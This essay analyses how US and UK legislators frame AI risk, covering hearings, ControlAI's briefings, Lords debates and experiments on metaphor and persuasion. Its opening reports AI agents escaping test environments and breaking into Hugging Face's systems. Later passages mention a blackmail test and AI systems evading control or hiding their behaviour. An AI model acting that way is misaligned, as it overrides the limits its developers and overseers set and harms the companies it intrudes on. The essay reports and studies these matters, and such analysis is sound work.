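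In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 51 House Democrats signed letters asking both companies how their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies. In September, Hawley wrote to Sam Altman citing "new, disturbing evidence", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) describes growing concern in Washington that AI programs could elude human control.

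Hawley chaired a hearing on 30 September called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". By 2026 "rogue" again referred to machines, as it had when Bengio used it at a July 2023 hearing for AI systems that escape control. Bengio estimated that good regulation might cut the chance of one appearing by a factor of 100. Later in that hearing, Russell used the word for criminals ("rogue AI, right, the bad actors"), and Blumenthal asked about "rogue nations".

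Calling an AI agent "rogue" is a slightly misleading metaphor, because it suggests an employee who has abandoned the job he was given. An agent that breaks into a computer may be pursuing its assigned task by a route nobody thought to forbid, or pursuing a goal it acquired in training. It hasn't turned against an earlier loyalty in either case. This affects what an investigator should look for, since the fault could be in the instructions, the training or the security of the test environment.

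In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter, president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, took a different approach from the witnesses of 2023. He told the senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about "what we have actually observed from AI systems", and his written testimony covered the Hugging Face incident and similar patterns across the industry. Painter could start from an event about ten weeks old, whereas Russell, in July 2023, had needed an imaginary email to make a warning from 1951 sound current.

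Hawley applied a shop's rule to AI companies, saying, "If you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) adds that he was preparing a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their agents, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. The rule is useful because it applies whether the agent misread its instructions or learned a bad goal, so a court wouldn't have to decide which. It works less well for damage that nobody could pay for.

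Hawley had already wanted to let people sue AI companies in 2023, when his worry was corporate power. Three years later, the break-in gave him a much better example to support the same remedy. The race metaphor had also survived. Liu reports that senators disagreed over whether slowing AI would hand China the "lead".

Reported incidents seem to have partly replaced thought experiments. A member who wants to show that AI can act against its developers' wishes can now cite the Hugging Face break-in, as Representative Neal Dunn cited a blackmail test in June 2025. This is an improvement, because anyone can investigate an incident, ask for the logs and check whether the first reports were wrong. But an incident that people survived and repaired is weak evidence about a system powerful enough to prevent repairs. To make claims about such a system, a speaker still needs an argument, such as those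 behind the gorilla problem and the paperclip maximizer, or an appeal to someone's authority.

Senator Bernie Sanders relied largely on the authority of experts when he told the Senate on 2 December 2026 that AI was a "national emergency". According to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), he called it a "product" that leading experts warn could "wipe out all of humanity", and complained that Congress was letting companies deploy it without basic safeguards. He conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026).

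Only a president can declare a national emergency, as *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) points out, so Sanders was speaking figuratively. The phrase suits demands for quick action, including his bill to ban superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) describes a political strategy "centered on human survival". Calling AI a "product" puts the responsibility on whoever makes and sells the system, as Hawley's rule does, and avoids presenting AI as something alien. Neither term explains why AI would wipe anyone out, so a listener would have to learn that from experts.

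## Westminster from 2023 to 2026: debates, briefings and a book

British peers have also relied on experts' authority, and their debates sometimes show who supplied it. The House of Lords debated advanced AI in general on 24 July 2023 and Lord Holmes's AI (Regulation) Bill on 22 March 2024. It held two shorter debates about keeping AI under human control on 8 and 29 January 2026.

A search of all four found no mention of King Midas, paperclips, gorillas or runaway trains. The table is based on a full reading of the 72 speeches. It counts each speaker once per debate and omits a whip who spoke only about timekeeping. The alignment column includes "misaligned" and similar words only where the speaker meant an AI system's goals. ControlAI is a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence.

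| Debate | Speakers | Speakers who mentioned alignment | Uses of "guardrails" | Speakers who named ControlAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2023 | 28 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 22 March 2024 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 January 2026 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 29 January 2026 | 11 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Six of the seven speakers who mentioned alignment did so in 2026. Both of the 2026 debates were about control, whereas the earlier ones also dealt with copyright, hospitals and jobs, so the rise doesn't show that peers in general had learned the idea.

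Speakers in three of the debates used the image of a genie leaving its bottle, but none mentioned wishes. Embryo research came up in all four debates, usually through Mary Warnock's committee or the regulator that followed it. Peers didn't need a campaign to tell them about that precedent. Lord Harries had served on the regulator, and Lord Clement-Jones recalled that a Lords committee had recommended Warnock's approach for AI eight years earlier.

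### Cortés, a horse and a pair of hands

In July 2023 Lord Ravensdale, an engineer, came closer to the gorilla problem than anyone else in these debates. He said the Aztecs had lived for thousands of years without much change until the "white sails" of Cortés's fleet appeared in 1519 and a few hundred men conquered an empire of millions within months (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

The Aztec comparison works better than the gorilla one in one way, because it shows that an organised society can lose to a much smaller force. The Aztecs were as intelligent as the Spaniards and had an army and a government. But Ravensdale left out how the Spaniards won. The war took about two years, smallpox killed a large part of the capital's population, and tens of thousands of the Aztecs' local enemies fought on Cortés's side. A legislator who knew this might worry less about a sudden arrival and more about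 people who would help an AI system for reasons of their own. The comparison also leaves out the fact that humans are building AI systems themselves, since the Aztecs had no part in building the Spanish ships.

Ravensdale concluded that a government can't regulate what it doesn't understand, and asked for a national research body. No other speaker mentioned Cortés. LBC's *House of Lords could be replaced by bots with 'higher productivity'* (2023) highlighted Lord Londesborough's joke about "peer bots". UK Parliament's *Lords debates development of advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) quoted the minister on "guardrails" but none of the disaster imagery.

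Eight months later, one of the most repeated images described the government rather than AI. Baroness Kidron quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, which had called the government's approach "all eyes, no hands", meaning that ministers were watching for risks without taking any power to prevent them. Labour's front-bench speaker quoted the phrase too, and Holmes adapted it in his closing speech, according to Hansard. All three credited the institute. The image probably appealed to legislators because Parliament can grant the missing powers.

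Another image changed meaning in the retelling. Baroness Finlay, a doctor, warned that trust "arrives on foot and leaves on horseback", meaning that patients would quickly lose faith in unreliable tools. Labour's speaker credited a baroness with "the horse analogy" but used it to say that government shouldn't wait until the horse had bolted to act. That was closer to an image Viscount Chandos had used, of ministers closing the stable door too late.

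### A briefing that starts with the signatures

Many speakers had outside help. In 2023 Baroness Primarolo thanked the Trades Union Congress for examples from workplaces, and the House of Lords Library (2023) prepared a briefing for all speakers. Lord St John had listened to a podcast the day before. He repeated its claim that half of leading AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction through loss of control, called it alarming, but said he did not share the "alarmist approach". Kidron had invited Geoffrey Hinton to address parliamentarians before the 2024 debate.

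ControlAI differs from these suppliers mainly in that it has been more persistent and has published its method. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez describes the meetings she held as one of its policy advisers between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third were with MPs, about as many with peers, and the rest with members of the devolved legislatures. She estimated that 80–85% of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI. A member of one politician's staff told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes.

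She advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction, because the listener will ask how, "placing the burden of proof on the advocate". She starts instead with the one-sentence statement of 2023, in which prominent scientists and company heads called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. She hands over the list of signatories, and politicians read the names and sometimes remark on Bill Gates. She explains why the signatories are worried only after that.

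García Martínez also wants politicians to leave with something they can repeat to constituents, such as that AI is "grown, not built" or that companies are developing agents as well as tools. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must first show that their products are safe. But she warns that a politician who knows about bridges, for example, may spend the rest of the meeting discussing them.

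This approach persuades openly, and García Martínez then explains the mechanism. For example, she tries to correct the belief that a system must be conscious or evil to scheme. But a politician is likely to remember the names better than the mechanism, and could then say that experts are frightened but be unable to explain what frightens them.

ControlAI's campaign has grown quickly. By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed its statement, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses, so about one MP in 14 had signed. About three full-time advisers had held more than 160 meetings, and nearly half of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. Fortune (2026) still gave the total as "more than 125" at the end of July. It compared lawmakers to a frog in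 slowly heating water, an image that no speaker used in the four Lords debates. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in four countries, and by September it was working with legislators abroad on bans on superintelligence, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

lgonza and a co-author call this one of the fastest campaigns of its kind in recent British history. They disclose that they belong to a community that ControlAI staff founded, and that ControlAI could comment on their draft. Their comparison also measures signatures. Friends of the Earth's climate campaign of 2005 took three and a half years, but it ended in an Act of Parliament. ControlAI had no law to show after 16 months. It also faced much better-connected opponents. The same authors found 530 recorded meetings between ministers and the AI industry over 15 months, and about one between ministers and ControlAI,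 though they note that the group mostly approached backbenchers.

Several peers have criticised the campaign's case. Baroness Stowell, who then chaired the Lords committee on communications, complained in March 2024 that "existential sci-fi scenarios" had narrowed the government's view of AI safety. She said this before ControlAI began its briefings, but the objection applies to them. Lord Skidelsky had said in 2023 that he didn't quite believe in "all those repentant Frankensteins", the developers who warn about their own work. García Martínez often hears a similar objection, that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investors. She answers that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares. This is a fair reply to doubts about their sincerity, but it doesn't show that their warnings are correct.

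### Where the wording matches

Lord Fairfax had help from a young AI researcher at Cambridge with his July 2023 speech, and from ControlAI with his speech on 8 January 2026. He cited the 2023 statement in both. In the first speech he mentioned academics before companies and quoted the statement in full, including its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2026 he attributed it to "Nobel Prize winners, leading AI scientists and CEOs of AI companies" and stopped after "global priority". ControlAI's own statement, which lgonza reproduces, lists the same groups in the same order and stops at the same point. Fairfax also thanked ControlAI, so he almost certainly took the wording from the organisation.

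His worry predated it. He told peers that he had first spoken on the subject in his twenties, after reading a book called *The Silicon Idol*. His proposed remedy changed more. In 2023 he wanted risk assessments, outside audits and incident reports, but in 2026 he wanted Britain to prevent the development of superintelligence at home and champion an international prohibition. The campaign may have persuaded him, but AI had also advanced considerably by then.

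Lord Goldsmith's speech on 8 January followed the order that García Martínez recommends. He began with the prizewinners, quoted the statement, named Sam Altman and Hinton among the signatories, and then gave the 3% estimate of how well people understand AI, which she also quotes. He did not thank ControlAI, but he had helped to lead its campaign, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. A sentence in that article about AI figures "blowing the whistle" while governments lag far behind is nearly identical to one in his speech, though he may have been repeating himself.

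Some similarities in wording are harder to trace. Goldsmith warned against being left "scrambling for retroactive solutions", and three weeks later Baroness Foster warned against being caught "scrambling with retroactive fixes". They could have used the same briefing, but Foster had also spoken immediately before Goldsmith in the first debate and may have remembered his phrase. Her description of AI as grown rather than built resembles ControlAI's, but a witness had used it in Congress the previous June.

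Baroness Ritchie named her source. She said her understanding, "thanks to helpful briefings by ControlAI policy advisers", was that no technical solution was in sight, and asked the minister for details. This was perhaps the best use of the campaign's material in these debates, because it gave the government a factual claim to confirm or dispute.

On 8 January, Clement-Jones also told the Lords one of Stuart Russell's stories, the email from aliens, and credited him, according to Parallel Parliament. Clement-Jones kept its meaning better than Senator Blumenthal had, because he went straight on to ask whether people would maintain control over increasingly powerful systems.

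### Sir Desmond Swayne's post

On 17 December 2025 the Conservative MP Sir Desmond Swayne told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he had been sent an unsolicited copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Swayne had never heard of Yudkowsky, but he read out an endorsement by the actor Stephen Fry. He admitted he had read only the introduction and promised to finish the book over the weekend.

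Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives an AI system goals its makers didn't choose. In one comparison, they note that evolution gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy, but people then invented sweeteners with no energy in them. They argue that a sufficiently capable AI would likewise pursue whatever goals it had acquired, at everyone's expense. This is close to Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip maximizer, in which the fault lies in the training rather than the instruction.

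None of that came up. Swayne turned to the right to life and asked the two witnesses to rate their concern about superintelligence from one to 10. Roman Yampolskiy answered "Eleven" and recommended the book. Ethan Mollick said four or five, and added that his number shouldn't stop the committee from "listening to the 11s". Yampolskiy later remarked that their average was about eight.

Swayne took the book's title as a warning, but it gave him no reason to ask what goals a system might learn. He next asked how to prepare.

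By March 2026 Swayne had signed ControlAI's statement. That month, according to lgonza, he co-sponsored an amendment that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. This is more than most members do after a hearing. The book may have contributed, but the transcript doesn't show who sent it, and there is no record of whether he finished it or when ControlAI first approached him.

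No speaker in the two January debates named the book or its authors, and the overlap in wording is too slight to show borrowing. Fairfax had mentioned Yudkowsky in July 2023, two years before the book came out, as someone who thought it was already too late.

The committee's chair, Lord Alton, took up Yampolskiy's comparison with weapons of mass destruction. In closing, Alton himself brought up the Chemical Weapons Convention, saying the parallel had struck him, "although it may not be perfect". Yampolskiy had also argued that no company had published a way to control superintelligence, which Baroness Lawrence called "scary stuff".

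### Definitions, good and bad

On 29 January 2026 Lord Strasburger defined misaligned systems as ones "whose goals have been changed so that they no longer align" with humanity's interests. His definition covers sabotage and systems that drift after release, but it leaves out misspecified objectives and learned goals, which can be wrong from the start. A legislator who relied on it would ask who had changed the goals, and might conclude that good security was enough.

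A minute later, he described power-seeking correctly. That description is a better guide to the problem than his definition, because it doesn't require anyone to have changed the system's goals.

Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives in the same debate, gave a more accurate short definition when he referred to "the dangers of non-alignment and AI pursuing different objectives from our own", according to Hansard. He opposed a one-sided moratorium because he feared North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence first. Strasburger, whose definition was less accurate, thought a moratorium was "our only hope", so understanding the problem evidently didn't settle what to do about it.

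The Bishop of Hereford came close to stating the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently, without using the term. He quoted a line that great minds are capable of "the greatest vices as well as of the greatest virtues", and said that actions based on intelligence alone could be very bad. He credited the line to Thomas Aquinas, but it is from Descartes. He also told a joke that intelligence is knowing that a tomato is a fruit, and wisdom is not putting it in a fruit salad. The joke fits the thesis less well than the quotation does, because it suggests a machine that lacks good sense. A misaligned system might have plenty of good sense and still pursue the wrong goal.

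On 8 January, Foster had distinguished intentional harm from "unintentional or reckless harm", which she thought would be harder to detect and regulate. Her examples were talking teddy bears and chatbots to which young people had formed attachments. They show that a product can do harm nobody intended, but legislators could learn little from them about a system that resists correction.

### Losing control without a clever machine

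Kidron gave the most developed alternative to the idea of an AI that outwits people by blaming systems that nobody is responsible for. Her example on 8 January was a £240 million contract that the Ministry of Defence had just awarded the American company Palantir for help with operational decisions. She said the state has no sovereignty if it cannot inspect such a system or stop using it. She wanted audits in Britain, public purchasing that builds domestic expertise, and more power for the AI Security Institute.

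Kidron's account has a practical advantage, because a committee can find out today who is allowed to switch a system off. But clear responsibility wouldn't stop a model from acquiring the wrong goal in training, and a system that hid its behaviour could evade a conscientious supervisor. The two accounts are compatible, and Kidron is listed among the supporters of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*. Its signatories evidently support binding regulation but don't necessarily agree about how people would lose control.

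Baroness Bennett, a Green peer, was more sceptical. She said there was a great deal of hype about human-level AI and cited experts who think language models will never reach it. She talked instead about a power cut in Berlin the previous Saturday, which had affected 45,000 households, four hospitals and 74 care homes, many of them until Wednesday. Northumberland was testing AI to predict floods in six river catchments, and she pointed out that the predictions would be no use without electricity and data.

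She also asked whether such a system could cope with a changing climate. Such a failure would resemble the one in the coin experiment, except that the system's predictions would be wrong rather than its goal. Her doubts about language models look weaker after another year of progress, but her point about infrastructure doesn't depend on those doubts. Lord Rees made a similar point in 2023, when he said he worried less about a takeover than about dependence on networks whose failure could spread around the world.

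Lord Tarassenko's five levels of AI also helped because the Google DeepMind paper he took them from separates narrow systems from general ones. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman at its one task without threatening human control. General AI, he said, was still at the lowest level, roughly that of an unskilled person. The paper dates from 2023, so that rating was more than two years old when he used it. The levels measure only ability, and a system at any level could have good or bad goals.

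Tarassenko dismissed a moratorium as unenforceable and preferred a step Parliament could take alone. Companies voluntarily let the AI Security Institute test their models, and he wanted the government to consult on making this compulsory.

Ministers of both parties gave much the same answer throughout. In March 2024 Viscount Camrose, then the Conservative minister for AI, said that legislating too soon could produce measures that didn't work or quickly went out of date. ControlAI now lists him as a supporter of binding regulation. On 8 January 2026, by then in opposition, he said that everyone knew AI needed "dynamic alignment" with human goals but nobody knew what that meant in practice. He may have changed his mind after a briefing, but he also no longer had to defend government policy.

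Lord Leong, replying for the Labour government that day, defended its policy of regulating most AI at the point of use. Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this gave "a free pass to general AI developers". Leong responded by asking at what level the government should regulate, since AI involves infrastructure, data and models. He later said that a single bill might miss something. Regulating at the point of use suits many ordinary harms, because a regulator that knows hospitals can judge a diagnostic tool better than a general AI authority. But such a regulator would see a model only after training had shaped its goals.

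Leong described the alignment problem in plain terms. He said the government was funding up to £15 million of research to ensure that advanced systems stay controllable and "follow human instructions" as they become more powerful. Three weeks later Baroness Lloyd said that the AI Security Institute was tracking abilities that might help AI evade control. She didn't take up Tarassenko's suggestion of compulsory testing, and said close collaboration with the companies was "the best way to proceed".

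## Why some metaphors spread, and what framing experiments show

On 25 July 2023, Stuart Russell offered the same senators two comparisons within about a minute, one to an email from aliens and one to King Midas. Senator Blumenthal repeated the alien email, and a British peer told it again in January 2026, but no senator repeated the Midas one. Russell's standing as a witness can't explain the difference, because he made both comparisons.

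The table lists six possible reasons a metaphor spreads, each with a case from Congress or Parliament that fits it and a case that doesn't.

| Explanation | Prediction | A case that fits | A case that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A respected witness or a briefing supplies it | Members use the supplier's wording | "All eyes, no hands", which speakers in the Lords credited to a research institute | King Midas, which came from the same witness as the email |
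| It fits in one sentence | Short comparisons spread further than long ones | The horse leaving the barn | Yampolskiy's squirrels |
| Listeners know the source story | Old stories spread further than new ones | The genie out of its bottle | The email, which Russell had to tell from the beginning |
| It comes with a remedy | Members repeat comparisons that tell them what to do | The 14-day limit on embryo research | Uranium in supermarkets, which came with an argument for liability |
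| It frightens | The most alarming comparisons spread furthest | Hinton's open-source nuclear bombs | Lord Ravensdale's Cortés |
| It suits a position already held | Members repeat what supports their plans | Social media, from which Blumenthal and Cruz drew opposite lessons | Uranium again, although Blumenthal and Hawley already had a liability bill |

Knowing where a legislator got their material explains their wording better than it explains their choice of metaphor. Lord Fairfax's list of signatories matched ControlAI's closely enough to show where he got it. But witnesses and campaigners usually offer several comparisons, and the legislator decides which to repeat.

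Brevity seems to help a metaphor spread only if the short version still contains the point. Anyone who hears that the horse has left the barn understands that somebody should have shut the door. Russell's mention of Midas was just as short, but it did not explain the myth.

Familiar stories do spread, but listeners tend to keep the meaning they already attached to them. Lord Empey brought up the *Terminator* films and then asked about hacking. Baroness Cass spoke of a genie escaping from its bottle but didn't mention it granting wishes.

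Research outside AI gives some support to the case for remedies. In *The Meaning and Measure of Policy Metaphors*, Schlesinger and Lau (2000) draw on 169 long interviews about American health care reform to argue that people understand a complicated policy partly by comparing it with a social institution they already know. They found that political elites and the public shared these comparisons. That would help explain why members so often want to treat AI like medicines, aircraft or embryos, since each has a regulator they can picture. Schlesinger and Lau also found that this reasoning was distinct from ideology, so members may not be choosing comparisons on political grounds alone.

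Fear is the weakest explanation for which metaphors spread in these cases. Nobody repeated the comparisons to squirrels or the conquest of the Aztecs, while "guardrails", which is not frightening, came up often. Evidence from arms control is mixed. Matthijs Maas's review for LawAI mentions an argument that campaigners against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines gained support by emphasising the injuries, but that this worked less well against "killer robots". People could see the injuries landmines caused, whereas the AI disasters in these debates were still hypothetical.

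The idea that legislators repeat metaphors that suit their existing positions fits much of the evidence, but it would also fit almost any other outcome. Posner and Conlan argue in *The Politics of Expertise* that political leaders find it useful to adopt experts' ideas when these are consistent with their coalitions and beliefs. Blumenthal wanted an agency before any witness spoke, and since 2023 Hawley has wanted to let people sue AI companies. Blumenthal didn't repeat the uranium story, and one could say that he already had his liability bill and didn't need the story. But if he had repeated it, the same bill would explain why. To test this explanation properly, a researcher would have to write down each member's position before the hearing and predict from it what the member would repeat.

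A seventh possibility fits more of the cases than any of the other six. The comparisons that spread tend to include a role for the legislature, since somebody has to answer the email, shut the barn door, install the guardrail or lend the government a pair of hands. Midas, the gorillas, the paperclip maximizer and the squirrels have no such role because they involve only the machine and its victims. The description of AI as "grown, not built" is an exception, since it reached both legislatures but concerns only the machine. This explanation was also drawn from the same cases it explains, so it needs testing on other hearings. If it is right, the comparisons that are most informative about alignment are less likely to spread.

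### Five stages and 55 analogies

Maas's review describes five stages at which metaphors can have an effect. They can affect which technologies people invent and fund, which scholars study those technologies and how, which problems reach the political agenda, which remedies policymakers consider, and how legislators and judges apply the law. Hearings mostly belong to the agenda and remedy stages, so a metaphor that never came up in a hearing could still have mattered earlier, for instance by persuading a student to work on alignment.

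One of Maas's examples is the word "cyberspace". For over a decade, the US military described the internet as a space, another domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and outer space. Maas says this expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. The example is plausible because the armed forces already organise themselves by domain. But a serious breach of military networks in 2008 also pushed the Pentagon towards a single command, and it might have created one without the metaphor.

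Maas's catalogue of 55 analogies shows that people have described AI in all these ways and suggests what each description brings to a policymaker's attention. "Black box", for example, draws attention to the lack of explanations but can hide the human decisions behind a system. The catalogue doesn't measure how often anyone uses each analogy, whether legislators have heard it, or whether it changed a decision. He calls it non-exhaustive, and it has no entry for King Midas, the gorillas or the paperclip maximizer. The nearest entry is "optimization process", which he links to the risk of a system pursuing the wrong target.

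Maas also argues that a metaphor can't be "wrong", only more or less suitable for some purpose. But a metaphor can be wrong if it implies something testable. A senator who thinks of a downloadable model as a product its maker can recall will be mistaken about what happens after its release, whatever the senator's purpose.

He is more persuasive when he argues that a vague term such as "ethical AI" lets people support the same programme without agreeing on what it means. Vagueness probably helps "guardrails" spread too.

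### Crime as a beast or a virus

Experiments can directly test whether a metaphor changes people's minds, which is a separate question from whether it spreads. In the best-known experiments, reported in *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in Addison, a fictional city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city, with the same crime figures in both versions. The students then said what Addison should do. Two coders who didn't know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement (such as more police and longer sentences) and social reform.

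In a later version, the texts differed by a single word. In another, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that used neither word. The table shows the share of people who favoured enforcement and includes the largest replication attempt by another team.

| Experiment | People | Beast | Virus | Literal wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, metaphor in several phrases | 485 | 74% | 56% | – |
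| 2011, metaphor in one word | 253 | 71% | 54% | – |
| 2011, synonym before a literal report | 236 | 64% | 65% | – |
| 2014, metaphor in one word | 1,026 | 53% | 55% | 56% |

The synonym test suggests that the word "beast" affects readers only when it describes crime, and that thinking about a beast isn't enough. The metaphor's position also mattered. When it came in the first sentence, 40% of people who read about a beast chose to look into policing or prisons, compared with 22% of those who read about a virus. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky moved it to the last sentence, the difference disappeared. If that carries over to hearings, a witness who uses a metaphor should open with it.

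Maas cites the study as evidence that metaphors have limited power, because most people who read about a virus still preferred enforcement. But that majority depends on how one counts the many people who simply asked for more police, which could mean punishment or prevention. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky used people's own descriptions of what the police are for, enforcement fell to 59% among those who read about a beast and 37% among those who read about a virus.

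Only 15 of the 485 students named the metaphor as important to their answer, and most pointed to the crime figures. If legislators are similar, a member who credits the statistics in a briefing may have been responding to its imagery. This makes members' own accounts less reliable as evidence of what changed their minds, though they are otherwise among the best evidence.

### Failed and successful replications

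The 2011 experiments had no group that read a literal description and no record of what participants thought before reading. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) added both. Some participants read that crime was a "problem", and some versions of the text left out phrases that might have reinforced either metaphor, such as "defense systems have weakened".

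Steen and colleagues ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people, and found no effect of the metaphor. In the two that recorded people's earlier views, reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever wording they saw. The first three experiments had only about a 28% chance of detecting a small effect, so they made the fourth (the 2014 row in the table) large enough to detect one.

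Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that public opinion had changed. Participants in the later studies ranked five policies, including neighbourhood watch programmes, which the researchers had counted as enforcement. On a scale from 0 for pure reform to 100 for pure enforcement, people had earlier rated neighbourhood watch at 59, but by 2014 they rated it at 37. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, they found an effect of the metaphor in Steen and colleagues' data.

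Changing how to score an answer after a failed replication invites suspicion, and the earlier rating came from only 35 people. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's new experiment is more convincing because it avoids the scoring dispute. They removed the neighbourhood watch option, had 521 people choose between street patrols and education reform, and found the original effect again. They also objected that "problem" isn't a neutral substitute for "beast", since it is less vivid as well as less metaphorical.

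In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) let people propose their own remedies for crime, as the first 2011 experiment had. The remedies differed depending on whether the text described crime as a beast or a virus. It made no difference whether the text said crime was a beast or was like one, so a witness who adds "like" to be careful may not weaken the comparison.

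A small effect that depends on the wording and the choice of answers seems more likely than no effect or the large one that the 2011 figures suggest. Wider evidence also suggests a small effect. Across 91 political experiments from 2000 to 2017, with 34,783 participants, metaphorical frames moved people in the expected direction by an average of 0.11 standard deviations more than literal ones, enough to take someone from the middle of a group to about the 54th percentile. An earlier analysis that pooled studies from 1983 to 2000 also found metaphors more persuasive than literal wording.

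Within that average, metaphorical words had an effect of only 0.04, while frames that treated a whole topic as something else, such as an election as a military campaign, had an effect of 0.22. Many people wouldn't call all of these frames metaphors, since a news story about candidates' "strategies" can read quite literally. Effects on beliefs (0.29) were larger than effects on attitudes (0.10). None of the studies measured political behavior. Studies in journals reported larger effects than unpublished theses and conference papers, so the true average may be even lower. The 2011 crime study isn't included because it had no literal version for comparison.

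Researchers who analyse political speech may also study different material from those who run experiments. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that the frames in discourse analyses were typically more negative and extreme than those in experiments. So experiments with mild metaphors can't establish what happens when a witness compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction.

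### Which metaphors people use for AI

Most recent research on AI metaphors counts or classifies them. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". They collected 11,790 usable answers over 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and sorted most of them into 20 groups, including tools, brains, gods and thieves. Over that period the metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer, on scores the researchers calculated with language models.

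The metaphors and these scores together accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, but they may have chosen the word because they already distrusted AI, so this doesn't show that hearing AI called a thief reduces trust. Because Cheng and colleagues asked people for a metaphor, the study also doesn't show what they would say unprompted.

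Results depend on which sources researchers study. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) combined interviews with computer analysis of news and Twitter posts. News coverage gave relatively more space to components such as smart home devices, while Twitter users gave relatively more to issues such as European law. Legislators might focus on different topics from either group.

Daniel Stone complains that researchers in this field define "frame" in conflicting ways and lend their claims authority by citing experiments they haven't understood precisely. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) proposes 49 standard categories, derived from 685 metaphors in an existing database and 82 earlier studies. Shared categories would make it easier to compare a Senate hearing with a Lords debate, but they wouldn't show how a metaphor affects listeners. Stone calls strategically chosen metaphors "highly persuasive",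 which is hard to reconcile with an average effect of 0.11.

Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent research, finds no academic metaphor analysis focused on talk of "guardrails" or "alignment". It quotes Jack Stilgoe, who asked whether guardrails help if we are on a dangerous path, or whether we should take a different one.

### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports one large experiment on AI messages with legislators. Researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. Some offices received a story about AI policy, some received expert information, and others received only background on the think tank. The researchers then measured how the offices engaged with the message.

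Stories did as well as expert information. LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) also reports that messages about ethical harm engaged legislators as much as messages about economic competitiveness, regardless of party. This counts somewhat against the idea that legislators respond only to what suits their politics, since one might have expected the parties to prefer different messages.

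However, legislators can engage with an email without changing their minds, and an aide may have read it instead. The stories also weren't necessarily metaphors. An account of someone treated unfairly by an algorithm is a narrative, but it doesn't compare AI to anything. The experiment supports the advice to tell stories to get attention, but it doesn't show whether legislators understand the problem better afterwards.

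Attention to an issue can also be shallow. *Setting the Agenda for AI*, which includes the same experiment, also analysed federal policy documents. These gave social and ethical questions a good deal of attention, but partly as an adjunct to economic innovation and competition between countries.

### Why a transcript cannot show cause

Researchers have begun to analyse AI hearings systematically. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, including those with Altman, Russell and the company insiders. The researcher marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them into themes and wrote memos on what speakers took AI to be. This is a good way to find assumptions that senators and witnesses share, because someone coding whole statements could catch a senator describing the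 Midas problem in other words, which a search for "Midas" would miss.

Coding which metaphors legislators use cannot show that a metaphor changed their views, because legislators choose their metaphors. Suppose 40 of 100 legislators favour licensing AI, and the comparison with nuclear bombs has no effect on anyone. Half of the 40 repeat it because it suits their case, and 10% of the other 60 also use it. Of the 26 legislators who use the comparison, 77% favour licensing, compared with 27% of the 74 who don't. The comparison would look persuasive even though it had changed nobody's view.

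Timing is weak evidence that a witness influenced a legislator. If a senator supports licensing a month after a hearing, the witness may have persuaded her, or she may have asked for that witness because she was already coming to support it. News events can also change her language and her opinion. *CoCoHD* (2024), a dataset of congressional hearings, lets researchers follow one member's language across committees and years. They could check whether a senator used a metaphor before the witness did, which would rule out some claims of influence but would not prove the others.

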